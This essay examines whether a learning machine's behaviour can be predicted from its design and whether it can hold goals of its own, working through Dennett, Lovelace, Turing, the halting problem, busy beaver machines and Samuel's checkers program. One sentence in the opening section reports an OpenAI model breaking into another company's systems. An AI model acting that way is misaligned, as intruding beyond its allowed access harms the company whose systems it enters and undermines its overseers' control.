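# Can a learning machine's behaviour be predicted from its design, and can it have goals of its own?

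## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Most computer programs are lists of instructions that a person wrote. Since the 1950s, programmers have also used another method, called machine learning. They write a procedure for adjusting a set of stored numbers, give the procedure examples or let it practise, and keep the resulting numbers. Today's chatbots are made this way, and so are AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

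Can a program of this kind do things its makers could not foresee, and can it have aims that are not theirs? A common argument answers no to both, in four steps:

1. A machine does only what its program lays down.
2. People wrote the program.
3. So people can foresee what the machine will do.
4. So any goals the machine shows are theirs.

Chris Gousmett, a retired information management professional in New Zealand, made a version of the argument in *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Otago Daily Times. He wrote that no AI can come to want to escape its limits or do what its programmers did not intend, "because an AI system is just a computer program". In his view, it cannot "develop a goal to pursue" and makes only the decisions its code provides for. He allows that a programmer might write something destructive into the code, but takes this to prove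 his point, since the aim would be the programmer's. The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026), an editorial published after an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, made the same argument, saying that the AI systems were "behaving exactly as they were designed to – by us". Such statements usually rely on a comparison with the pocket calculator.

### Prediction and goals

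The conclusion about goals in step 4 does not rest on the conclusion about prediction in step 3, although the "so" between them suggests that it does.

Programmers wrote every rule in the chess programs of around 1970. Even so, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, observed that the best of these programs had already become too complex for their designers to predict by working through the design. Step 3 fails for such a program. This does not affect step 4, because the program's purpose was still the one its programmers gave it, which was to win at chess.

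Something can also be predictable and still have goals of its own. Dennett imagines a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everyone knows which way the mouse will go, but nobody concludes that its appetite for cheese belongs to the person predicting this. It would be odd to say so even of a breeder who had selected the mouse for its appetite. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) makes a similar argument about machines. He argues that to find out whether an AI system has free will, we should ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to treat it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, rather than whether its algorithms are indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable.

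Step 4 therefore needs its own support, which its better defenders supply. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane grants that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but holds that the goals ultimately driving them come from the humans who program and instruct them. On his view, an agent's sub-goals mean nothing without the human aim they serve, just as a footballer's aim of running past a defender means nothing without the larger aim of scoring. Because this argument depends on where goals come from, surprising behaviour doesn't refute it, so it is harder to answer than the four-step version.

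### What a learning system is

In a *hand-coded program*, people write all the rules of behaviour. A *learning system* adjusts stored numbers, called its *weights*, in response to data or experience, so its behaviour depends on both its code and what it trained on. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large systems whose weights are the strengths of connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. People write the algorithm that changes the weights to improve the model's performance when it makes a mistake in training, but they don't write the weights themselves.

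One weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose a program has to fit the rule *y* = *wx* to two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). It starts with *w* = 0 and measures its error by a *loss*, here half the sum of the squared errors:

L(*w*) = ½[(*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 4)²] = (5/2)(*w* − 2)²

The slope of this curve at any *w* is 5(*w* − 2). At each step the program moves *w* downhill by 0.1 times the slope, which is 0.5(*w* − 2), or half the remaining distance to 2. The same program can also run, unchanged, on the points (1, −3) and (2, −6).

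| Step | *w*, trained on (1, 2) and (2, 4) | *w*, trained on (1, −3) and (2, −6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −2.625 |
| Eventually | close to 2 | close to −3 |

For an input of 10, which neither training set contained, the first machine answers about 20 and the second about −30. Someone who has only the code cannot tell which answer to expect.

Premise 1 still holds, since both machines do exactly what their code and weights specify. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because people wrote the code but not the 2 or the −3. Even Gousmett's simplest example, a car-park system that reads number plates, is often partly written and partly learned. A programmer writes the rule for charging by the hour, but the part that recognises a muddy "8" may well be a learning system.

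A defender can fairly reply that people chose the data too, so *design* should cover everything the makers choose: the code, the structure of the system, the training data and the training objective (in the example, lowering the loss). It does not cover the resulting weights. Anyone who knows the whole design in the example can calculate the final weight without running the program. It is the sum of the products *xy* divided by the sum of the squared *x*s: (2 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 2. So learning does not by itself make a machine unpredictable.

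Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are so large, typically with billions of weights, that nobody has a formula of this sort for them. Engineers get the weights by running the training instead. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

Two other kinds of training matter for the cases below. In *reinforcement learning* the program learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a score called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The makers decide what earns reward but do not specify how to earn it. It is an open question in each case whether the finished system aims at reward, at what the makers meant it to measure, or at nothing.

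*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job. Suppose the one-weight program has settled at *w* = 2 and someone trains it for one more step on the point (1, −3). The slope is now 5, so *w* drops to 1.5. The new example concerned only the input 1, but the answer for 10 has also changed, from 20 to 15, because all the program's answers depend on the same weight. A large model has far more capacity to learn new examples without changing its other answers, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that outcome.

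### Determined and predictable

The inference from the premises to step 3 treats being determined and being predictable as the same property. A machine's behaviour is *determined* when code, weights and input fix it, so that the same run gives the same result. It is *predictable* when someone with the design can work it out beforehand, with less effort than running the system and watching. Without that condition about effort, every determined program would count as predictable, because one could always run a copy first. Running a copy is a sensible precaution, but it is a way of observing the behaviour, and step 3 claims that the behaviour can be known before it is observed.

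A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and ordinary code then draws one using those probabilities. The draws normally come from a formula that starts from some number. If that number is counted as part of the input, the input determines the answer, apart from small hardware effects.

Dennett's early paper distinguishes three ways of predicting such a machine. Taking the *physical stance* means working from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature, which for a computer is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Taking the *design stance* means following the program and assuming that each part does its job. Step 3 relies on this stance, but it had stopped working for the best chess programs by 1971. That left the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine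 has certain goals and information, and asking what it would be rational to do. An opponent who could not trace the program's calculations might still guess its next move by looking for a good one.

Such predictions are coarse. Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them, and the intentional stance may not narrow the choice further. A weak player can be sure of losing to a program without being able to predict any of its moves. Calling a machine predictable or unpredictable therefore means little unless one specifies whether the prediction concerns the outcome, the general kind of behaviour or the exact act.

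The chess program is also an awkward case for the step from 3 to 4. Forecasts of its play succeeded because the forecaster credited it with a goal, so their success is hardly evidence that it had none.

### Three senses of "goal"

"Goal" is the most slippery word in the argument, and a thermostat set to 20 degrees is a good place to take it apart.

A system has a goal in the *behavioural sense* if it reliably brings about some outcome from many starting points, so that citing the outcome helps predict what the system does. A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets this definition because it runs the boiler until the room is back at 20, whether the room starts at 12 degrees or 17, and even if a door is left open for a while. Dennett treats the thermostat as the simplest case of a thing that can be described in terms of belief and desire, and concedes that an engineer can understand it perfectly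 well without those terms. He excludes a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wished to stay where it is, because ascribing that wish to it does not help us predict anything we did not already know.

A goal in the *represented sense* is an outcome that is encoded inside the system and steers its choice of actions. A digital thermostat stores the number 20 and compares it with a reading, so perhaps it has a goal in this sense too, but only barely, because nothing inside it is about heat in particular. As Dennett points out, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea separates the two senses by using "outcome-directedness" for accounts based only on behaviour and reserving "goal-directedness" for those that require real internal representations.

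The third sense is a *goal of its own*, which belongs to the system and not merely to its makers or users. Hardly anyone thinks the thermostat has one, since the person who set the dial is the one who wants the room warm. People disagree about what a machine would need in order to have one. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, holds that present AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals that differ from what people want, but that later systems could have purposes of their own. Step 4 concerns this sense. Gousmett's claim that an AI cannot develop a goal is fairly modest if he means a goal of its own, but very bold if he means that training can never produce a goal in either of the other two senses.

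The first two senses need separate evidence, because behaviour can mislead. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the skill, not because it lacks the goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well while that is useful to it. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move one step at a time through small text mazes towards a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square in every run. Fetching the key was then an *instrumental goal*, one pursued only because it helps to reach another.

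Next the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might have thought the model liked keys, but it reached the marked square in almost every run. The researchers also trained small decoding programs, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the square it had to reach. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This is decent but not conclusive evidence for a goal in the represented sense, because a network does not always use the information that a probe can read from it.

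Some philosophers doubt that any such test can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The same behaviour fits many descriptions, and they conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The thermostat's goal can likewise be described as a room at 20 degrees or a sensor at 20 degrees, but an experiment can show which description predicts better. With a hot lamp next to the sensor, the boiler stays off while the room goes cold, which favours the second. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment can settle every finer distinction. Dennett's answer, which seems good enough for most purposes, is that anyone is free to describe a system in terms of goals or not, but whether the description predicts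 what the system does is a matter of fact.

Eight cases follow, from the pocket calculator to the AI agents of 2026. Two questions apply to each: what could someone who had the design have foreseen, and whose goal did the machine pursue, in which of the three senses?

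## The pocket calculator, whose every rule was written by hand

A pocket calculator suits the four-step argument better than almost any other machine. Engineers wrote all its rules, it has no weights, and nobody worries about what it will do next. But few users know, or need to know, how it adds. They predict its answers by arithmetic rather than by following its circuits, because the rules of arithmetic fix the right answer independently of any machine.

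In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined a conversation in which a machine is asked to add 34957 to 70764. It pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, but the mistake may be deliberate. The machine has to pass for a human being in a guessing game, and Turing later remarks that a machine programmed for this game would get sums wrong on purpose. Arithmetic therefore predicts a machine's answers only if someone built the machine to do arithmetic correctly.

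Even then, the user can know beforehand that an answer will be right without knowing what it will be. Hardly anyone can say what 48,271 × 6,935 comes to without working it out, which takes longer than pressing the keys. If a prediction has to be quicker than running the machine, the digits of a long product cannot be predicted.

To predict some of a calculator's answers, a user has to know something about its design as well as school arithmetic. On many simple calculators, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 gives 0.9999999 because the machine keeps only the first few of the endless 3s. Entering 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20 on a calculator that does each operation in turn and 14 on one that multiplies first.

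The calculator comparison is right about purpose, since a strange digit may suggest a flat battery or a rounding rule but never that the calculator is pursuing another goal. As an argument about prediction, it depends on features that many programs lack: a standard of correctness independent of the machine, calculations that always finish after a few steps, and rules that stay the same from one sum to the next. No standard like arithmetic determines the right reply to a request for a poem. *Reading11*, an undated blog post on a University of Notre Dame site, likens today's AI to a calculator or an abacus, but acknowledges that a trained network has no lines of code that anyone could trace to explain a decision. Its comparison concerns AI's lack of understanding and doesn't help predict what AI will do.

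### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The idea that a machine does only what people tell it is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, planned a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine, which would take its instructions from punched cards. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation with her own long notes. Babbage never completed the engine, so Menabrea and Lovelace described a machine that nobody had seen work.

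In the last note of *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace made her famous remark that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to prevent exaggerated hopes, but in the same paragraph she also warned against undervaluing a new machine once the excitement has passed.

Lovelace would not have liked to see the Analytical Engine compared with a calculator. She insisted that it did not belong with mere "calculating machines", since its cards could specify any combination of operations. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and people had to compute its starting figures first. The Analytical Engine's users would have to know which operations to specify, but nobody would need to have worked out the result beforehand. Her example was the motion of the Moon, for which three astronomers had computed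 about 295 coefficients. Fourteen of these differed in sign between calculations, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She expected the engine to eliminate such errors of computation.

Lovelace accepted the first two steps of the argument, but her notes do not support the third. People would know what they had ordered the engine to do but not what result it would produce, which was the reason for building it. They could also be mistaken about the orders, since she granted that the cards might "give it wrong orders" even if the mechanism worked without error.

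Mark Halpern's essay *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, defends her remark as the basis for understanding what computers are. Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, takes it to mean that a computer can do *only* what we know how to instruct it to do, but can do *all* of that. The second part explains why computers keep achieving things that look like thought, since programmers keep finding new procedures for them to carry out.

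Halpern does not defend step 3 either. He writes that a designer can put so many layers of processing between what a system detects and what it does that nobody can foresee how it will handle a particular situation. The result may horrify the programmer. Halpern still holds that the system has decided nothing, and that any responsibility lies with the programmer or the person who put the system to use. Like Cochrane's argument about sub-goals, this position does not depend on the system's behaviour being predictable.

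### Turing's replies

Turing pointed out in his 1950 paper that the Analytical Engine was a *universal* machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can think for itself, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could have done so too. Lovelace had no evidence of this and, as Turing says, no obligation to claim it. Halpern accuses Turing of exploiting the fact that Lovelace did not actually write "only", but that is not the point Turing makes.

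Turing also considers the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answers, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", and explains that he calculates too little, or in a hurry. He assumes that the voltage at one point is the same as at another, forgets that he assumed it, and turns out to be wrong. A critic may fairly say that a more patient engineer would not have been surprised. Halpern objects that surprise is too ambiguous to prove anything, since an audience is surprised when a conjuror's elephant vanishes and also when it fails to. He is right that surprise is no evidence of thought, but it is some evidence about foresight, which is what step 3 concerns.

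Turing's better reply is that it is a fallacy to assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but nobody has ever found out by reading them. Similarly, someone who has read a program may not know everything that follows from its rules.

Turing's last example was a program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He was answering people who thought that if a machine, or a man, followed fixed laws, an observer could discover them in a reasonable time, "say a thousand years".

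The challenge is about prediction by someone who sees only the numbers going in and coming out, so it does not apply to step 3, which is about people who have the program. Turing says that anyone with the full table of a machine's states can predict what it will do, and that a digital computer could do the calculation. But a computer that works through the table is running a copy of the machine, so this shows only that the machine is determined. It does not show whether someone with the table can do better than run a copy, a question Turing had partly settled in the 1930s.

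### Why no method works for every program

Some programs stop and others run for ever. A program that counts upwards until it reaches 100 will stop, and one that counts upwards until it reaches a number smaller than zero will not. The *halting problem* is to find one method that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether the program will stop. No such method exists. The usual proof goes like this:

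1. Suppose somebody has written a program H that solves the problem. Given the text of any program and an input, H always answers either "stops" or "never stops", and is always right.
2. A programmer can then build another program, D, with H as one of its parts. D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "never stops", D stops at once.
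4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs for ever. If H answers that D never stops, D stops. H is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

Nothing in D is random or learned. It is a short hand-coded program, apart from the part that cannot exist.

The logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* applies to any property of what a program computes, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly for all programs whether they have such a property. One example is whether a program ever prints the number 7. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints a 7. The new program prints a 7 exactly when P stops, so a method that could always tell whether a program prints a 7 would solve the halting problem. A similar construction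 works for the other properties. Turing used a question of this type in 1950, when he asked whether a given machine would ever answer "Yes" to anything.

These theorems rule out a method that always gives a correct answer for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. A calculator adding two eight-digit numbers goes through the eight columns one at a time, so it must finish. A method can also check many programs if it is allowed to answer "unknown" sometimes. Engineers who need a guarantee write their programs so that a proof is easy to find.

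The theorems apply to machines with unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed memory and no further input has a limited number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it must repeat one, and it will then go through the same cycle for ever. In principle, then, one could settle the question by waiting, but the wait could be impractically long. Turing estimated that the Manchester machine had about 2 to the power 165,000 states, a number with almost 50,000 digits, and any phone today has far more states than that.

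### A program with ten entries

Even a short hand-coded program can be hard to predict. *Turing machines*, the simplest computers that mathematicians study, have a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. A table determines what the machine does next. The following table, from *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), has five states, A to E. The entry "1RB" means write a 1, move one cell to the right and go into state B.

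| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | stop | 0LA |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. Its first four steps write four 1s in a row and bring it back to state A, one cell to the left of the last 1. It then passes through C into E. It would have stopped after seven steps if it had found a 0 there, but it finds a 1, changes it to 0 and carries on. It stops after 47,176,870 steps, but following it like this for a page or two gives a reader no idea of when that will happen.

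Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, and its step count has been known since then. For another 35 years, nobody knew whether any other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. The mathematician Tibor Radó had posed this kind of problem in 1962 as the *busy beaver* game. S(*n*) is the number of steps in the longest run of any *n*-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*, because such a program would solve the halting problem for these machines. One could run any *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps, and if it was still going, it would never stop.

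In 1990 another researcher, Allen Brady, predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. An online group of several hundred people, most of them without academic posts, finished the proof in 2024, and a proof-checking program called Coq verified it. They had 181,385,789 machines to settle, not counting duplicates. No method works for all machines, so they wrote many that each worked for some, and tried them in turn on each machine until one gave an answer. Thirteen machines were left unsettled and needed individual proofs. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is devoted entirely to proving that one of the thirteen never stops. The Coq version of that proof takes almost 7,000 lines, although the machine's table has only ten entries.

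Another of the thirteen, Skelet #1, runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a repeating pattern. A computer that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need more than 10²⁶ years to get that far. The group proved that the machine never stops, which no one could have found out by watching it run. This is prediction in the full sense, and it took far less time than running the machine would have, although it still took skilled people years of work.

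With six states the difficulties grow quickly. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine, found in June 2025, that is known to stop, but only after so many steps that nobody could physically write the number out in standard notation, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). Another six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, subtracting a half from the result whenever the number it multiplied was odd. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues report a probability estimate that puts the chance of this below one in 10 to the power 224 million, but in 2025 no one had proved that the machine never stops. They warn that such estimates have sometimes been wrong about other machines.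 Still, the estimate gives strong reason to expect that Antihydra will never stop, so a machine's behaviour can sometimes be predicted without a proof.

Larger tables can encode famous problems. Mathematicians have built a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. For years nobody knew whether it would stop. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof means that the machine will run for ever, which the halting theorem never prevented anyone from discovering.

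Ordinary mathematics is also not enough to determine whether some particular machines ever stop. One with 748 states searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds one. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove from those axioms that the search will go on for ever, unless the axioms are contradictory. Whoever wrote the machine's table of rules could explain every line of it and still be no more able than anyone else to prove that the machine never stops.

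### When the only way is to run it

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram gave the name *computational irreducibility* to the idea that predicting some processes takes about as much work as running them. Many of his examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under his Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is white will next be black if it or its right neighbour is black, and a cell whose left neighbour is black will next be black only if it and its right neighbour are both white. When the row starts with a single black cell, the successive colours of that cell look random. Wolfram conjectured that nobody could find the millionth colour much faster than by working through the steps.

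That is a stronger claim than the halting theorem, because it concerns a fixed number of steps rather than an endless future. It is also harder to establish, because failing to find a shortcut does not show that none exists, and a rule whose pattern looks complicated may still have one. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. This also produces an intricate pattern, but a formula gives any row directly. For example, after 1,024 steps from a single black cell, only two cells are black, each 1,024 places from the starting cell.

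A system can also be irreducible for one question and still allow a shortcut for another. Even if there is no shortcut to the colour of a particular cell in Rule 30, the rule implies that after 1,000 steps the pattern cannot have spread more than 1,000 cells in either direction. Similarly, a programmer who can't predict what a program will write may still be able to guarantee that it never writes outside its own folder. For safety, such a guarantee is often more useful than a prediction of the exact output.

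So step 3 can fail even for a table with ten entries, far smaller than the chess programs Dennett had in mind. Programmers do much better when they write a program with a proof in mind, as the makers of calculators in effect do. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know even less about what went on inside it.

But the unpredictability does not give the machine a goal. Describing the five-state machine as wanting to stop would not help anyone find the number 47,176,870, and the description would fit a machine that stops after seven steps equally well. Marxen and Buntrock, not the machine, wanted a long run. The calculator is far more predictable, yet it has a slightly better claim to a goal in the behavioural sense, because it gets the right answer from any pair of numbers and knowing this helps to predict the display. Its claim is still weaker than the thermostat's, because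 an ordinary calculator does not compare its result with a target and try again. If a fault changes a digit halfway through a sum, it shows the wrong number.

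## Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat its author

Turing estimated in 1950 that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a human in his guessing game, even if they discarded none of their work. He proposed writing a much simpler program, a *child machine*, and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, much as reinforcement learning does. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

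Turing saw that the idea of a learning machine might seem paradoxical. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it seems that learning could not change them. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules for changing them stay the same. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws. In the one-weight program described earlier, learning changed *w* but not the instruction to move it downhill.

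Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In an ordinary computation, people try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, he found it strange to say, as Lovelace did, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

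People could soon test these expectations on a program that played checkers (draughts in Britain). Arthur Samuel of IBM, who studied machine learning in his spare time, showed an early version on television in 1956. Three years later, he reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer after only 8 or 10 hours of play.

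### How the program chose a move

Samuel picked checkers because the rules are simple, but nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. Exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. He calculated that this would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second.

The program looked only a few moves ahead, normally at least three, counting both sides' moves, and further when captures were pending. It scored each position it reached and then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move allows two replies, which lead to positions scoring +15 and −5, and another move allows replies that lead to +7 and +3. The first move is worth −5, because the opponent would choose that reply, and the second is worth +3 for the same reason, so the program plays the second.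 Programmers call this method *minimax*.

The score was a sum:

Score = *P* + *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*t*₁₆

Each *t* is a term that compares the two sides in some respect, such as how many squares they can move to or how well they control the centre. Each *w* is the weight of one term, which Samuel called its coefficient. The program used 16 terms at a time, from a list of 38 Samuel had drawn up.

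*P* is the piece advantage, in which a king counts for three points and an ordinary piece for two. Samuel fixed this term by hand, and the learning procedure never altered it. He described it as, in effect, one of the instructions "defining its task". With the sign of *P* reversed, the same program would play give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would make it better at that game. A player wins at ordinary checkers when the opponent cannot move, and the program tested for this separately. But it could seldom search far enough ahead to reach such a position, so for most of a game it used piece advantage as a proxy for winning.

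Samuel had to give the program more of a goal than winning. One version learned by rote: it stored positions with their scores, eventually more than 53,000 of them, and looked them up in later games. Two kings can nearly always beat one, so once the program had stored all positions of this kind as wins, every move would lead to a winning position, and it would have no basis for choosing a move that made progress over one that wasted time. Samuel therefore reduced a position's score slightly for each move ahead it lay, which made the program choose quick wins and slow defeats. He called this a sense of direction and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed for lack of it.

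### How the weights changed

The rote learner played good openings but remained weak in the middle of the game. Samuel's other version adjusted the weights instead of keeping a library of positions. The program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This was a crude way to escape a poor set of weights that no small change would improve.

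Within a game, Alpha learned from a number that Samuel called *delta*:

1. At its turn, Alpha scores the position on the board and stores the contribution of each term.
2. At its next turn, it scores the new position by looking ahead, and subtracts the stored score. The difference is delta.
3. If delta is positive, the earlier score was probably too low, so the terms that had favoured Alpha should have counted for more and those that had counted against it for less. If delta is negative, the opposite holds.

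This works because even a rough score is more reliable when it comes from several moves ahead. The program was learning to estimate from the current position alone the score it could otherwise get only by looking ahead.

For each term, Alpha kept a score between −1 and 1 that recorded how well the sign of the term's contribution had agreed with the sign of delta. Alpha gave larger weights to terms with higher scores. If a term's score fell below zero, Alpha reversed the term's sign, so a feature that had counted in a player's favour now counted against that player.

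A small update shows how quickly the weights could move. The starting figures are the two highest in a list that Samuel printed after 42 games of a later series: 0.45 for one term, here called A, and 0.40 for another, B. The weights in that list are powers of 2. The leading term has a weight of 2¹⁸, and the exponents of the others are roughly in proportion to their figures, which gives B a weight of 2¹⁶. (Samuel's text describes a gentler conversion, but this is the one that fits the printed weights.)

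Suppose that the pieces are level, the other terms are all zero, and Alpha is one point ahead on A and one point behind on B. The position scores 262,144 − 65,536 = 196,608, which looks good for Alpha. At the next turn the look-ahead gives −100,000, so delta is −296,608. A had raised the score and therefore disagreed with delta, while B had lowered it and agreed. Each figure now moves part of the way towards −1 or +1. The fraction is one sixteenth for a term that has seen little use, and it shrinks as the term is used more:

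A: 0.45 + (−1 − 0.45)/16 ≈ 0.359

B: 0.40 + (1 − 0.40)/16 ≈ 0.438

B now leads and gets the weight 2¹⁸. The exponent for A is 18 × 0.359/0.438, or about 15. A counted four times as much as B before the update and now counts one-eighth as much. The position that scored 196,608 would now score −229,376. Anyone who knows the procedure can do this calculation, but only after the value of delta is known from the game.

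The program also changed which terms it used. After every move, it put a mark against the term with the lowest figure. A term that collected eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms, but he knew of no satisfactory way to do that. He had also failed to define some of the ideas that experts seemed to use, so he put in many overlapping terms and hoped that together they covered what mattered.

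Delta has a serious weakness as a training signal because it compares the program's scores only with one another. If the program scored every position by counting the squares on the board, the score would never change and delta would always be zero. The scoring would look perfect but be useless for playing checkers. Samuel pointed this out in a footnote, adding that the compulsory piece-advantage term prevented it. That term therefore both specified the task and kept the program's learning tied to the game.

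### What happened in the first 28 games

Samuel began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights, and let the program play 28 games against itself.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term (at least) | Quality of play, as Samuel reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | 8 | Improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
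| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Approaching that of "a better-than-average player" |

Beta was by then playing with weights that Alpha had learned, so the five losses at the end do not mean that the program was getting worse. The program discarded and replaced 29 terms, most of them twice. At least 20 terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so a feature that had counted most heavily for a position at one time counted most heavily against it at another. Samuel concluded that the procedure worked and was surprisingly fast, but that the learning was "quite erratic and none too stable".

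He then looked for the causes. Bad moves by the opponent often distorted the program's learning, because a position that improves after a blunder appears to have been better than its score. The program also ranked new terms at the top on too little evidence, and it credited spectacular moves instead of the quiet moves that had prepared them. Samuel had earlier found that the program had to rescore the stored position every time the weights changed. He wrote that this may seem trivial, but neglecting it had made the weights swing back and forth like the current in a badly designed electrical circuit.

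After Samuel corrected these faults, a second series went more smoothly. In its first 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during some of the games. After 13 or 14 games, the program's adjustments had shown that many terms had started with the wrong sign. The finished program played the opening poorly and the middle game well. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the single king was in a double corner, although it was ahead on the term that defined its task.

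Samuel could predict that the program would make only legal moves, would value a king above an ordinary piece and, if the method worked at all, would improve. He could not predict which features it would come to rely on or which phases of the game it would play well. Nobody had a formula for the final weights like the one that gives *w* = 2 in the one-weight example, so the program had to play the games to find them.

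Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher only partly fits Samuel's program. The program regularly printed its 12 leading terms with their figures. Samuel had defined every term himself, so he could see from the list, for example, that control of the centre by kings had become important. He knew far more about the inside of his program than anyone knows about the inside of a large language model, but he did not learn which terms had become important until the games had been played.

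The program's reputation grew beyond its strength. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the win historic but says that people came to exaggerate it and that it left the false impression that checkers was a solved game. Step 3 needs only the more modest claim that the program became better than Samuel, who was no expert, and that claim does not depend on the Nealey game.

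### Wiener's warning

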